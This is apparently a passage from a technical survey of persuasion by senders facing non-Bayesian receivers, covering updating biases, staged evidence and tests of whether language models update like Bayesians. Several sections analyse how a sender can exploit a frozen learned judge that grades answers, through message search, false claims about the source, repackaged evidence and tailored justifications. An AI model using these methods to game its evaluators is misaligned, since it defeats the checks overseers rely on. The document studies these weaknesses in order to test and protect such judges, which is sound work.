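The conservative judge gets more verdicts right than the Bayesian because the prosecutor has to give her better evidence. If she gave the prior a weight of 5/7, only proof of guilt would raise her belief in guilt to 0.5, so the prosecutor would have to reveal the truth. She would then get all 100 verdicts right. With any more weight on the prior, she would never convict. De Clippel and Zhang find the same pattern for a consumer with a bias against a product. The firm has to recommend the product more selectively, so the consumer benefits from the bias, up to a point.

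The conservative judge's two estimates are both wrong, but they also average to the prior of 0.3, because she estimates 0.5 in 54.5% of cases and 0.06 in the rest. The estimates of the judge who neglects the base rate average 0.38. An auditor who only compared the average estimate with the prior would therefore detect the base-rate neglect but not the conservatism.

If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, he always does at least as well with a Bayesian receiver as with a conservative one. This ranking can reverse when he also cares about the state. In an example from de Clippel and Zhang, an employee, Abe, gathers evidence on a new venture that is as likely to be good as bad. If the manager launches it under Abe, he gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. But if she becomes more than 80% sure that it is good, she gives it to his colleague Bob, and Abe gets nothing.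 With a Bayesian manager, Abe has to hold back evidence, and his best expected payoff is 0.25. With a manager who puts a weight of 0.1 on the prior, he can reveal more without losing the venture to Bob, and he gets 0.30. De Clippel and Zhang also prove that no two different updating rules with invertible distortion functions can be ranked across all persuasion problems.

### Which mistakes fit the method

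An updating rule has a distortion function exactly when the receiver's estimate depends only on how likely the message is in each state relative to the other states. Her estimate must therefore stay the same if the message's probability halves in every state, if the message is renamed, or if the other messages she might have received change.

Many well-known biases pass this test. De Clippel and Zhang include receivers who pull every posterior towards a favourite belief, receivers who trade accuracy against the comfort of believing what they prefer, and receivers who overweight small probabilities when they decide. A Bayesian with a different prior from the sender's also qualifies. So does the rule that economists use most often for biased updating, which David Grether proposed in 1980:

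posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

Bayes's rule has α = β = 1. A receiver with α below 1 neglects base rates, as the judge above did with α = 0.5. A receiver gives the evidence too much weight if β is above 1 and too little if β is below 1.

Other mistakes fail the test because they depend on how the sender presents his evidence. A receiver with correlation neglect treats every item as independent, even when several repeat the same finding. If the prosecutor submits K copies of one test result, the judge multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio K times, so she convicts as long as (3/7) × (1/q)^K is at least 1. At the largest q that meets this condition, the conviction rate is 75.8% with two copies and 94.3% with ten. Her estimate changes with the number of copies even though the correct posterior stays the same, so no single D describes her. De Clippel and Zhang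 cite a theorem by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin that a sender with enough correlated items can get close to his best conceivable payoff from such a receiver.

Someone who reads a report one section at a time and averages the resulting beliefs also has no distortion function. A person who sometimes misreads contrary evidence as support has none either, because the same message can then lead to two different beliefs.

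Even where the graph works, the revelation principle may fail. With a Bayesian receiver, this principle lets the analyst consider only messages that recommend an action, because the sender can merge two messages that lead to the same action without changing anything. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be a working type A, a working type B or defective, and the seller labels defective machines "A" or "B" at random. A Bayesian puts the chance of a defect at 1/3 after either label, and also after "works" if the seller merges the two labels into that one. A buyer with α = 1 and β = 2 puts it at 1/5 after either label but at 1/3 after "works". If she buys only when the chance is at most 1/4, the seller loses the sale by merging the labels. De Clippel and Zhang show that, with three or more states, the revelation principle fails for every rule of Grether's type with β different from 1. With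 two states, it holds for any distortion function that rises with the correct posterior.

### Giving the evidence in steps

So far the receiver has seen all her evidence at once. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) lets the sender split the evidence into steps. The receiver updates after each step, treats the result as her new prior, and acts only at the end. Splitting the evidence makes no difference if the receiver is Bayesian.

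It makes a large difference for the judge who neglects the base rate. The prosecutor can start with a report that contains no information, which still moves her estimate from 0.30 to 0.40 because she discounts the prior. She then discounts the new prior as well. A single informative test gives a conviction rate of 86.6% after one empty report and 93.0% after two. With more steps, the rate approaches 100%, as it would with a fixed receiver. Kobayashi considers such extreme outcomes unnatural in some contexts and suggests limiting the number of steps or choosing another rule.

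A conservative judge can be exploited in a different way. The prosecutor first uses the test that leads her to convict 54.5% of defendants. The test shows that the rest are innocent, but she still puts their chance of guilt at 0.06. He then gives them a second test, which would flag any guilty defendant and also flags 4.1% of the innocent. For a flagged defendant, Bayes's rule would raise her estimate from 0.06 to 0.61. She moves only 0.8 of the way, to 0.50, which is enough for her to convict. The second test raises the share of defendants convicted to 56.4%, and all the additional people convicted are innocent.

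An updating rule is divisible if two pieces of evidence lead to the same belief whether the receiver updates on them together or one after the other. Kobayashi shows that the sender gets the same payoff from one step as from two in every persuasion problem if and only if the rule is divisible. The result assumes that the distortion function is continuous and invertible, that it never rules out a state which the correct posterior leaves open, and that conclusive proof leads to the same belief whatever the prior. In Grether's family, the divisible rules are those with α = 1.

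A single conviction rate does not show which updating mistake a judge makes. In one step, the prosecutor can raise q to (3/7)^(α/β), so the conviction rate depends only on the ratio of α to β. A judge with α = 0.5 and β = 1 convicts 75.8% of the time, as does a judge with α = 1 and β = 2. But the second judge's rate cannot rise with more steps. An empty report distinguishes the two, because it moves the first judge's belief to 0.40 and leaves the second's at 0.30.

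### Small mistakes of unknown form

If a modeller does not know what mistake the receiver makes but knows that the receiver loses little utility from it, the receiver fits the model of approximate best response that Chen and Lin use, with δ as the largest loss she tolerates. The model also covers a receiver whose posterior is slightly wrong. Lin and Chen show that if her belief is within ε of the correct one in total variation distance and all her utilities lie between 0 and 1, she loses at most 2ε.

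The general bound from Chen and Lin allowed up to 70% convictions at a tolerance of 0.03, but we can be more exact in the courtroom example. If the correct posterior is ν, convicting gives the judge 2ν − 1 more than acquitting, so a judge with a tolerance of 0.03 may convict from 0.485 upwards and may acquit up to 0.515. If she convicts whenever her tolerance allows it, the prosecutor gets 0.3 / 0.485 = 61.9% convictions. If she acquits whenever her tolerance allows it, he can aim just above 0.515 and get nearly 58.3%. Chen and Lin call this kind of change robustification, where the sender gives up a few convictions so that the receiver has a clear reason to do what the sender wants.

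The prosecutor is less safe if the limit of 0.03 applies to the judge's average loss over all cases, because she can then make a larger mistake in a few of them. If she errs in his favour, wrongful convictions can exceed correct ones by at most 3 per 100 defendants, so his conviction rate is at most 63%. If she errs against him, she can follow his evidence most of the time and ignore it when that hurts him most. Lin and Chen's formula puts the highest conviction rate he can then guarantee at 0.6 − 2√(2 × 0.3 × 0.03) + 0.03, or 36.2%. This requires a test for which about 64% of the defendants it flags are guilty. They prove that, in general, the sender's possible gain is at most proportional to the limit δ, while his possible loss can be proportional to √δ.

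These results require every action to be the receiver's only best choice at some belief. Chen and Lin give an example where this condition fails. There are two equally likely states. The receiver gets 1 if she takes her second action in the second state, and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 if the receiver takes her first action in the first state, and 0 otherwise. In the standard model, he reveals the state, she breaks the tie in his favour, and his expected payoff is 1/2. But her second action is never worse for her than her first, so she can take it every time without loss, which leaves the sender with 0.

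The prior must also give every state a positive probability, and the general bounds weaken as the rarest state becomes rarer, so they are a poor guide when correct answers are rare. If one answer in 100 is correct and the receiver tolerates a loss of 0.01, Chen and Lin's bound does not rule out the sender getting every answer accepted. For a judge rewarded for correct verdicts, as in the courtroom example, a direct calculation shows that the sender can get at most 3% of answers accepted.

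A learned judge can break several of these assumptions:

- Its loss may be small only on data from earlier senders, as it was for the model trained on the investigators' reports.
- It may have no utility function at all. If its comparisons form a cycle, "within δ of the best" has no meaning.
- One of its verdicts may never be the best choice. If training rewards only correct verdicts, "unsure" is such an action.

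Lin and Chen prove that the upper bound does hold for receivers that learn over many rounds using an algorithm with no swap regret. In hindsight, such a receiver could not have gained much on average by replacing one of its responses to a signal with another every time it gave that response. A frozen judge does not learn between rounds, so this result does not guarantee the bound for it.

Yang and Zhang study how hard it is to compute the scheme that guarantees the sender the most. The revelation principle fails here too. Even with only two actions and three states, a sender who merely recommends actions may get half of what he could guarantee with richer messages, because each message has to correspond to the whole set of actions the receiver might take in response. Yang and Zhang give efficient exact algorithms for problems with few states or few actions, and a slower approximation for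 the rest. They also show that no exact algorithm runs in polynomial time on all problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A judge that only passes or fails answers has just two actions, so its builder should not rely on the calculation being too hard for the sender.

### Noisy and unknown receivers

If the same message under the same scheme leads to different actions, a discrete-choice model may fit. In this model, the receiver adds random noise to the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest total. For the usual choice of noise, the judge convicts with probability

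1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2ν − 1))),

where a higher λ means less noise. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, show that the concave envelope still gives the sender's best result if we use his average payoff at each posterior. The same holds if the receiver distorts her posterior before choosing. They also ran an experiment with 400 online workers, and report that their model described people's choices better than the Bayesian one and led to a more effective policy.

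When λ = 10, the test that works best against a Bayesian brings the judge to a posterior of 0.5, where she convicts only half the time, so the conviction rate is 30%. The prosecutor does better by aiming for a posterior of 0.62, where she convicts 92% of the time. He can bring 48% of defendants to that level, for a conviction rate of 44%. Noise therefore makes him flag fewer innocent people. A language model that samples its verdict chooses a label by a formula of the same form, with its internal scores in place of λ times the expected utilities, but those scores may not follow a correct posterior.

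A sender may also not know which of several judges he faces. De Clippel and Zhang show that he can average his payoff over the possible distortion functions and take the envelope of that average. If the judge is equally likely to be conservative or to neglect the base rate, the prosecutor should prepare evidence strong enough to convince the conservative judge. That evidence also convinces the other judge, so the chance of conviction is 54.5%, compared with 37.9% for evidence that convinces only the judge who neglects the base rate.

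### Receivers who adopt the sender's interpretation

Sometimes the sender does not control the evidence but can explain what it means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a receiver who starts with a default account of how the evidence arises. She adopts the sender's account instead if it makes the evidence at least as probable as the default does, and then uses it to update her beliefs by Bayes's rule.

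This limits the sender. To bring the judge to a posterior of ν, an account must give the evidence a probability of at most 0.3/ν, because a higher value would require a probability above 1 for guilty defendants. For ν = 0.5 the limit is 0.6, so the prosecutor can turn a piece of evidence into grounds for conviction if its probability under her default account is at most 0.6.

The honest investigators from the previous section wrote "guilty" in 34% of their reports and "innocent" in 66%. The prosecutor cannot explain away "innocent", because the judge's default account makes it too probable. But suppose each "innocent" report also mentions whether the interview took place in the morning or the afternoon, with both equally common. Each version then has a probability of 33%. After seeing the report, the prosecutor can offer an account in which that exact version is typical of guilty defendants,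 and the judge convicts everyone. If he had to commit to one account before seeing the report, the probabilities it assigned to the possible reports would have to add up to 1, and he could not get everyone convicted.

Long, detailed evidence is improbable under any default account, so an explanation made up afterwards can fit it much better. A judge that scores an answer together with its justification may be vulnerable to such explanations if it accepts whichever one fits the details best.

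### Matching the model to the receiver

For a learned judge with frozen parameters, the choice of model depends first on what is in the input. If the input contains no information about how the sender chose the message, the judge cannot react when the sender changes his scheme, and the fixed function is the right model by construction. The other models apply only if the judge sees such information, for example a note that the sender gains from acceptance, or if its developers retrain it on the new sender's messages.

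If the judge does have this information, the modeller can keep the message the same, change the scheme behind it, and compare the judge's estimate with the correct posterior under each scheme. The modeller can then use the pattern of errors to choose a model.

| What the receiver does | Model | How to find the sender's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to a message in the same way under every scheme | Fixed function | Search for the message with the best response |
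| Gives the correct posterior under every scheme | Bayesian | Concave envelope of the payoff |
| Gives a wrong estimate, but always the same one for the same correct posterior | Distortion function | Concave envelope of the distorted payoff |
| Changes its estimate when the sender copies or repackages the same evidence | Correlation neglect or a similar rule | Search over ways of presenting the evidence as well as over schemes |
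| Varies its action when nothing else has changed | Discrete choice | Concave envelope of the average payoff |
| Reads the same evidence differently when the sender explains it | Adopted interpretation | Compare how well each account fits the evidence |
| Loses little against the current sender, in no clear pattern | Approximate best response | Upper and lower bounds |

If the third row fits, the modeller should also vary the prior and the likelihood ratio separately to estimate α and β. If α is 1, analysing a single message is enough. If α is below 1, the sender may gain by splitting his evidence into steps, and the single-message analysis understates what he can achieve.

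A receiver may fit several rows, or the tests may not settle which row it fits. Someone who wants to protect a judge should then assume the model that gives the sender the highest payoff, while a sender who needs a guarantee should assume the one that gives him the lowest.

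## Testing whether a language model updates like a Bayesian

A language model with frozen parameters might still behave like a Bayesian, because its prompt may describe the sender and the model can reason about that description before it answers. A tester can check whether the model's estimates drift in a predictable direction, whether its decisions follow from its estimates, and whether its estimates change when the description of the sender changes.

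### The martingale test

By the martingale property, a Bayesian's current belief does not predict which way it will move next. To test a model for this, we record its probability for many claims, let it receive information or reason further, and record the probabilities again. We then regress the change on the starting belief:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b_prior + ε, where Δb = b_posterior − b_prior.

For a Bayesian, β₁ is zero. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the estimate of β₁ as its score. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the paper calls entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, as they do when a model gives new information too much weight.

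Suppose a model rates two claims at 0.2 and two at 0.8. If it ends at 0.1 and 0.3 for the first pair and 0.7 and 0.9 for the second, the average change is zero for both pairs, so the slope is zero. If it instead ends at 0.05 and 0.25 for the first pair and 0.75 and 0.95 for the second, the first pair falls by 0.05 on average and the second rises by 0.05, so the slope is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

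A model that ignores all evidence also gets a slope of zero, and a model that a sender has completely deceived can get one too. The model trained on the investigators' reports learned that "guilty" is nine times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. If it applies this ratio at every prior, a prosecutor who always writes "guilty" moves its estimate from 0.1 to 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.79 and from 0.5 to 0.9. The changes are 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4, so the slope across these priors is exactly zero, but the average change of 0.43 shows the problem. A tester should report the average change as well as the slope, and should include messages from a sender who has a stake in the outcome.

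Underreaction may take two steps to detect. The conservative judge moves 0.8 of the way to the correct posterior, and after one test her estimates average to the prior. But the defendants she puts at 0.06 are all innocent, and 55% of those she puts at 0.5 are guilty. If conclusive evidence then arrives and she again moves 0.8 of the way, her low estimates fall by 0.048 and her high ones rise by 0.04 on average. The slope at this second step is the gap between those average changes divided by the gap between the estimates, which is 0.088 / 0.44, or 0.2.

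### Two studies with opposite results

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and peer review at a machine-learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. A separate model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the belief expressed at each step.

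With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and system prompt had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. At a score of 0.1, the gap between a belief of 0.8 and a belief of 0.2 widens by 0.06 with each step of reasoning. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. Results were less uniform with debate, where 12 of the 18 forecasting scores were negative, though none of the 18 was statistically distinguishable from zero. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions.

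Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the reverse. They asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best combination of components, such as the amino acids in a protein or the ingredients of a reaction. The models proposed experiments in ten rounds and saw the results after each one. Another model then read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each component was to be in the best combination. All five models overreacted to the data on all six datasets in this analysis, whether the prompt gave the full chemical background or none. Their beliefs moved about three times as far on the first update as on later ones.

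Akke and colleagues also corrected a bias in the score. If the reading of a belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will appear to have drifted back. With true beliefs of variance V and independent errors of variance σ², a perfect Bayesian gets a slope of −σ² / (V + σ²) instead of zero. For a standard deviation of 0.2 in the beliefs and 0.05 in the errors, that is −0.06, which is larger in size than the average forecasting score that He and colleagues found. The corrected score uses the reading from one step earlier, whose error has no part in the change:

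M̃ = Cov(Δb_t, b_{t−1}) / Cov(b_t, b_{t−1}).

For a simulated Bayesian with noisy readings, the original formula gave −0.035 and the corrected one 0.002, which was within sampling error of zero.

A second measure led to the same conclusion about the models. It compares the squared movement of a belief with the fall in uncertainty, which are equal on average for a Bayesian. When the judge faces the prosecutor's best test, her belief moves from 0.3 to 0 in 40% of cases and to 0.5 in 60%, so its average squared movement is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06. Her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), also falls by 0.06 on average, from 0.21 to 0.15. The models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell.

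Random error cannot explain why the two studies disagree, because it pushes the slope down and would have hidden some of the entrenchment that He and colleagues measured. A systematic error might have created that entrenchment. If the model used to rate beliefs scores longer arguments as more confident, high ratings will rise and low ones will fall as arguments get longer, even if nothing else changes. He and colleagues compared their ratings with those of three other models and two people and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, but all of these raters could share the same bias.

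The more likely explanation is that the models were reacting to different things. The study by He and colleagues examined the models' own reasoning and left their response to new outside evidence for future work. Akke and colleagues supplied fresh data in every round, and they present their result as complementing the earlier one. A model may become more convinced of its first view when it has only its own arguments, but give too much weight to new data when it receives them. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) supports the second part of this explanation, since it found that models given a series of news items often revised their forecasts when the human forecasters used for comparison did not. But neither martingale study tested the same models on the same questions with and without new evidence, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

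A learned judge that reads someone else's answer and justification is receiving outside information, so overreaction is probably the greater worry. Neither study used information chosen to persuade the model.

### Measuring the size of the update

When the correct posterior is known, a tester can compare the model's update with it and catch a model that ignores evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between models' updates and those prescribed by Bayes's rule. Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the score and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But every model updated too little. The score can't detect this, because a model whose updates are always half the correct size still scores 1. Such a model has β below 1 in Grether's formula.

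*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without a reasoning phase could not reliably compute even simple posteriors. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates in strategic games became less Bayesian as the interaction went on. It also found that in the early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes's rule more closely than their stated beliefs did, so stated probabilities may not be the right thing to measure.

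### Do decisions follow stated beliefs?

Suppose a model puts the chance of illness at 0.3 for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If that probability reflects all the information the model used, about 30% of each group, diagnosed and not, will be ill. If instead 45% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the others are ill, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out.

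*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on four medical tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. The models gave their probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed in the strict statistical sense, but by different amounts. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and by 15% for Llama.

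Their other condition is that a higher stated probability should shift choices towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly met it, six were consistent with a weaker version, and one violated it. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the observed behaviour could have come from a nearly rational decision maker who held the stated beliefs. They add that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still meet both conditions.

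They also tested something close to Bayes plausibility. They asked the models for the probability that a patient was ill, the probability of each possible value of a further fact about the patient, and the probability of illness given each value. The average of the conditional answers, weighted by the probability of each value, should equal the first answer. The models typically missed this equality by much more than a simple statistical model did, and those that did well on decisions did not necessarily do well on this test. The same test could be used on a learned judge by replacing the further fact with the sender's possible messages.

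Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single hidden number per case could account for a model's answers to 16 prompts. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden opponent) and forecasts of social science experiments. For the strongest models, a belief inferred from some answers ranked the others correctly in about 80 to 95% of comparisons. Asking the best models for a probability once recovered over 90% of this predictive power.

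Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This framing should not matter to someone who maximises expected value, who would act when the probability exceeds one third whether a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm or a bet pays two to one. A sender who can choose how to frame the decision can exploit this difference without changing the evidence.

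Smolin and Wilder then had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A sender who wants to predict a judge that reasons before its verdict must therefore sample it repeatedly.

A model's decisions can be consistent with its beliefs even if those beliefs are wrong. The stale model's verdicts matched its estimates even when the prosecutor was deceiving it.

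### Does the response depend on the sender?

The objection from in-context reasoning is that a model with fixed parameters can still respond differently to the same message. The response f(m, c) depends on both the message m and the case c, and c can include a description of the sender. If that description changes whenever the sender's strategy does, f can give the correct posterior each time. For example, a model told that the prosecutor always writes "guilty" could disregard the word, as a Bayesian would.

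*Information Bargaining* (2025) lends this some support. Five language models first played persuasion games with published theoretical solutions. Two models with a reasoning phase, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, matched the theory well enough to be used in the main experiments. As receivers, they took the structure of the game into account and formed more sophisticated rules for acting on messages. So some models can reason about a sender when the prompt describes the game. Because these two were selected for matching the theory, the experiments are weak evidence about models in general.

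Such reasoning can restore the Bayesian account only if the model meets the same requirements as the Bayesian judge in the courtroom. The judge observes the sender's scheme directly, but the model depends on its prompt. The prompt must either describe the scheme truthfully or give enough detail about the sender's incentives, knowledge and available messages for the model to work it out.

The judge will find it hard to infer the sender's scheme from his incentives if he has searched for messages that suit that judge. The sender's choice depends on how the judge responds, so the judge would have to predict its own response to messages it has not seen. If the judge is told in the prompt that the sender would have sent the best-scoring message whatever the truth, it can avoid this calculation by ignoring the message.

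The description may also be false. Suppose the judge assigns probability w that the honest investigators wrote the report and 1 − w that it came from the prosecutor who always writes "guilty". The probability of a "guilty" report is then 1 − 0.1w if the defendant is guilty and 1 − 0.9w if the defendant is innocent. With a prior of 0.3, the judge should convict only if 0.3(1 − 0.1w) is at least 0.7(1 − 0.9w), that is, if w is at least 2/3. At w = 0.5, the correct probability of guilt after a "guilty" report is only 0.43. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) similarly models a receiver who updates on a mixture of the stated information structure and another one, with a weight that represents her trust.

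If the sender writes the description, he will say that he is one of the investigators. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) notes that a sender can freely make claims about the source, and that these carry little information when interests differ, as in cheap talk. A description from the developers is more credible but can go out of date, because a model in training changes its strategy with every update. Nobody has a list of the current probabilities that it will write each justification. Many judges get only the request and the response, with no description.

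The test from the previous section, which keeps the message fixed and changes the scheme behind it, should therefore include false descriptions of the scheme, since a judge that trusts every description is easy to mislead. We should also check that the judge discounts the right messages. *Correction or Manipulation?* does this by having a user push a model towards a wrong answer when the model is right and towards the right answer when it is wrong. This separates how well the model distinguishes the two cases from how readily it gives in overall. A judge that only becomes less ready to give in will reject more true claims along with the false ones.

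A general warning may have this kind of effect. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models assessed how reliable other participants' reports were. When the prompt warned one model that reports were not always accurate, its average trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. But it declined to assess reporters described as Black in 72% of cases, up from 34%, and those described as white in 37%, up from 13%. Other models responded differently. The warning included neither the rate nor the direction of errors, so even a Bayesian could not have derived an exact correction from it.

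### Models and people as receivers

People take a speaker's motives into account. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it had private funding. It also cites evidence that a Bayesian model of the adviser best describes how people discount advice. People also make systematic errors. Akke and colleagues cite experiments with drawn cards in which people updated too much on weak signals and too little on strong ones. They also cite a later study in which language models overreacted to weak signals.

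Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison in persuasion games, in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They built the games from records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Six language models acted as the court, saw the evidence in three rounds, and gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after each. With no instructions about updating, the larger models' estimates correlated moderately with approximate Bayesian posteriors, and the smaller models' followed them less closely.

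Cheng and colleagues varied the order of the evidence, which should not affect a Bayesian's final belief. They report that all the models convicted more often when the prosecution's evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes's rule, and compare this to motivated reasoning in people. But the two orders have revealed the same evidence only after the third round, so only differences after that round can show such a bias. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases with the prosecution's evidence first and in 22% with it last, and both rates could be reasonable given the evidence it had seen.

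To compare the models with people, Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's α and β to historical verdicts from 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and put the fitted rule into the models' prompts. With this rule, the stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better than when they were asked to play a judge with a certain character. This does not show that the models update like people by default, because the prompt supplied the updating rule.

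The experiment also shows that the prompt can substantially change a receiver's decisions. When the evidence for the defence came first, DeepSeek V3.1 convicted in 12% of first-round cases under the Bayesian instruction and 41% under an instruction to overweight the evidence. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has some control over the distortion function. The games did not test whether a model adjusts for a sender's selection of evidence, because the sender's incentives never changed and every court eventually saw all the evidence.

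### Training for Bayesian updating

Developers can train a model on Bayesian answers rather than rely on it to reason its way to them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two ways of doing this on a flight-recommendation task, where the model has to infer something hidden from a few observations. Training on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model made the model's behaviour nearly Bayesian, but training on the true answers did not. Unlike the true answers, the Bayesian outputs reflect how strongly the evidence supports an outcome. The model trained on Bayesian outputs also encoded quantities from Bayes's rule in its middle layers and used them, to some extent, in its recommendations.

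Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models to follow stated updating rules, including Bayes's own and several biased ones. The reward was 1 minus the distance between a model's estimate and the posterior that the rule required. On parameter values outside the training range, the average error fell by 26.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.237 to 0.175. An error of 0.175 is still large for a judge whose verdict changes at 0.5. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes another method, which rewards an agent's belief for fitting the evidence available at the time rather than the hidden truth, because rewarding a match with the truth would favour a lucky guess over a sound estimate.

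These methods need a correct posterior to train towards. Cheng and colleagues could compute one because their trials used roughly independent evidence and they had estimates of its strength. For a judge of written answers, developers would have to know how often the sender gives a particular justification when the answer is right and when it is wrong. Using frequencies from earlier senders would give the judge another outdated model of the sender. To teach the judge to adjust, training has to vary the sender's scheme and include a reliable sign of which scheme is in use.

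Researchers can also use simulated receivers to train senders. When Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade a mixture of receivers instead of only Bayesian ones, the senders moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further on average, and an advantage remained when GPT-5-mini was the receiver.

### Ordinary inputs and inputs found by search

All these tests average over inputs that nobody selected for their effect on the model. Yamin and colleagues limit their conclusions to the distribution of cases they evaluated. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly argues that controlled experiments with small networks show that a trained model can approximate Bayesian updating on the tasks tested, but not that it does so on arbitrary prompts.

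Suppose a sender can choose among 10,000 wordings, and a judge is perfectly calibrated on all but one, where its calibration gap is 0.6. That wording adds only 0.00006 to the average gap across all wordings, and a test on 1,000 randomly chosen wordings would miss it about 90% of the time. But a sender who finds it can use it in every case, so the judge's average gap on his messages is 0.6.

Better average scores therefore do not bound how much a sender can gain by searching over messages. To get such a bound, a tester has to repeat the tests on messages that a search has selected for high scores. Even then, a good result covers only searches about as thorough as the tester's own.

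## Working out what queries and gradients give the sender

How much a sender can gain by searching depends on what he can learn about the receiver beforehand. He can test messages on a Bayesian receiver to learn how much evidence she needs, but he still has to supply it. With a fixed receiver, testing can also show him which messages it responds to wrongly, and gradients help him find those messages faster.

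### Questions to a Bayesian receiver

In the courtroom example, the prosecutor knows that the judge convicts at a posterior of 0.5. Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, study a sender who lacks this kind of knowledge. Their receiver has a type, which can affect both her belief about the state and how much she gains from acting. The types are ordered from the most sceptical to the easiest to persuade, and the sender knows how common each one is. The receiver chooses whether to act, and the sender always wants her to.

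Before committing to a signalling scheme, the sender can make up to K queries to a simulation oracle. Each query consists of a scheme and one message from it, and the oracle returns the receiver's best action after that message under that scheme. The query has to include the scheme because a Bayesian receiver's response to a message depends on the scheme that produced it. The sender then commits to a scheme, the receiver observes it, and the game continues as in Bayesian persuasion. In practice, the oracle could be a trial on a few customers or a machine-learning model of the receiver.

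Suppose the judge's prior is 0.3 and she convicts at a posterior of at least 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 or 1, with each threshold equally likely. If the prosecutor knew her threshold t, he would get convictions in 0.3/t of cases, which is 75%, 50%, 40% or 30%, for an average of 48.75%. If he has to choose one scheme without knowing her threshold, his best average is 30%.

To find out whether her threshold is at most 0.6, he asks how she would respond to g from a test that flags every guilty defendant and 2/7 of the innocent ones. That message gives her a posterior of exactly 0.6. Harris and colleagues show that every query in their main model likewise splits the ordered types at one point, so two queries are enough to identify one of four types.

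The sender's best first query depends on how many queries he has. With only one, he should separate the most lenient type of judge from the other three, which raises the expected conviction rate to 41.25%. Splitting the four types into two pairs would give 40%. With two queries, he should split the types into pairs first, because the second query can then identify the type exactly and he gets the full 48.75%. If he started by separating out the most lenient type, he might have three types left and only one query to separate them, so his expected rate would be 46.25%.

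The general algorithm avoids this problem by planning all the queries together. K answers can sort the types into at most 2^K groups, so the algorithm first finds the best 2^K − 1 dividing points and then chooses among them by binary search. If there are many states and types, it rounds each to about 1/ε values. Harris and colleagues prove that the sender's payoff is then within a constant multiple of ε of the best possible, and that choosing the queries takes time at most proportional to ε⁻⁷, plus the time to read the input.

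The oracle may also be wrong about the type. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − γ, at most a share δ of the population lies between the simulated type and the true one. The sender can then prepare evidence for a receiver slightly more sceptical than the simulated one. Up to constant factors, his payoff is then (1 − γ) times the best payoff, minus δ, so small errors in the simulation reduce it only slightly.

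More flexible queries make planning harder. Harris and colleagues consider an oracle that accepts any division of the types into groups and returns the group containing the receiver's type. Choosing the best K queries from a given list is then NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in all cases. Their proof uses the problem of covering a set with K of its listed subsets. Each subset becomes a query that identifies every type in it but groups all the others together, so K queries identify every type only if their subsets cover the whole set. Planning is also more complicated when the receiver has three or more actions, since one query may separate more than two beliefs.

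No number of queries can get the sender more than he would get if he knew the receiver's type from the start. For a judge who convicts at 0.5, that limit is still 60%, because she responds to the scheme he announces and updates correctly. Harris and colleagues say their results extend, with minor changes, to a receiver who treats false private news as true. Her starting belief is wrong, but she still applies Bayes's rule to the sender's messages.

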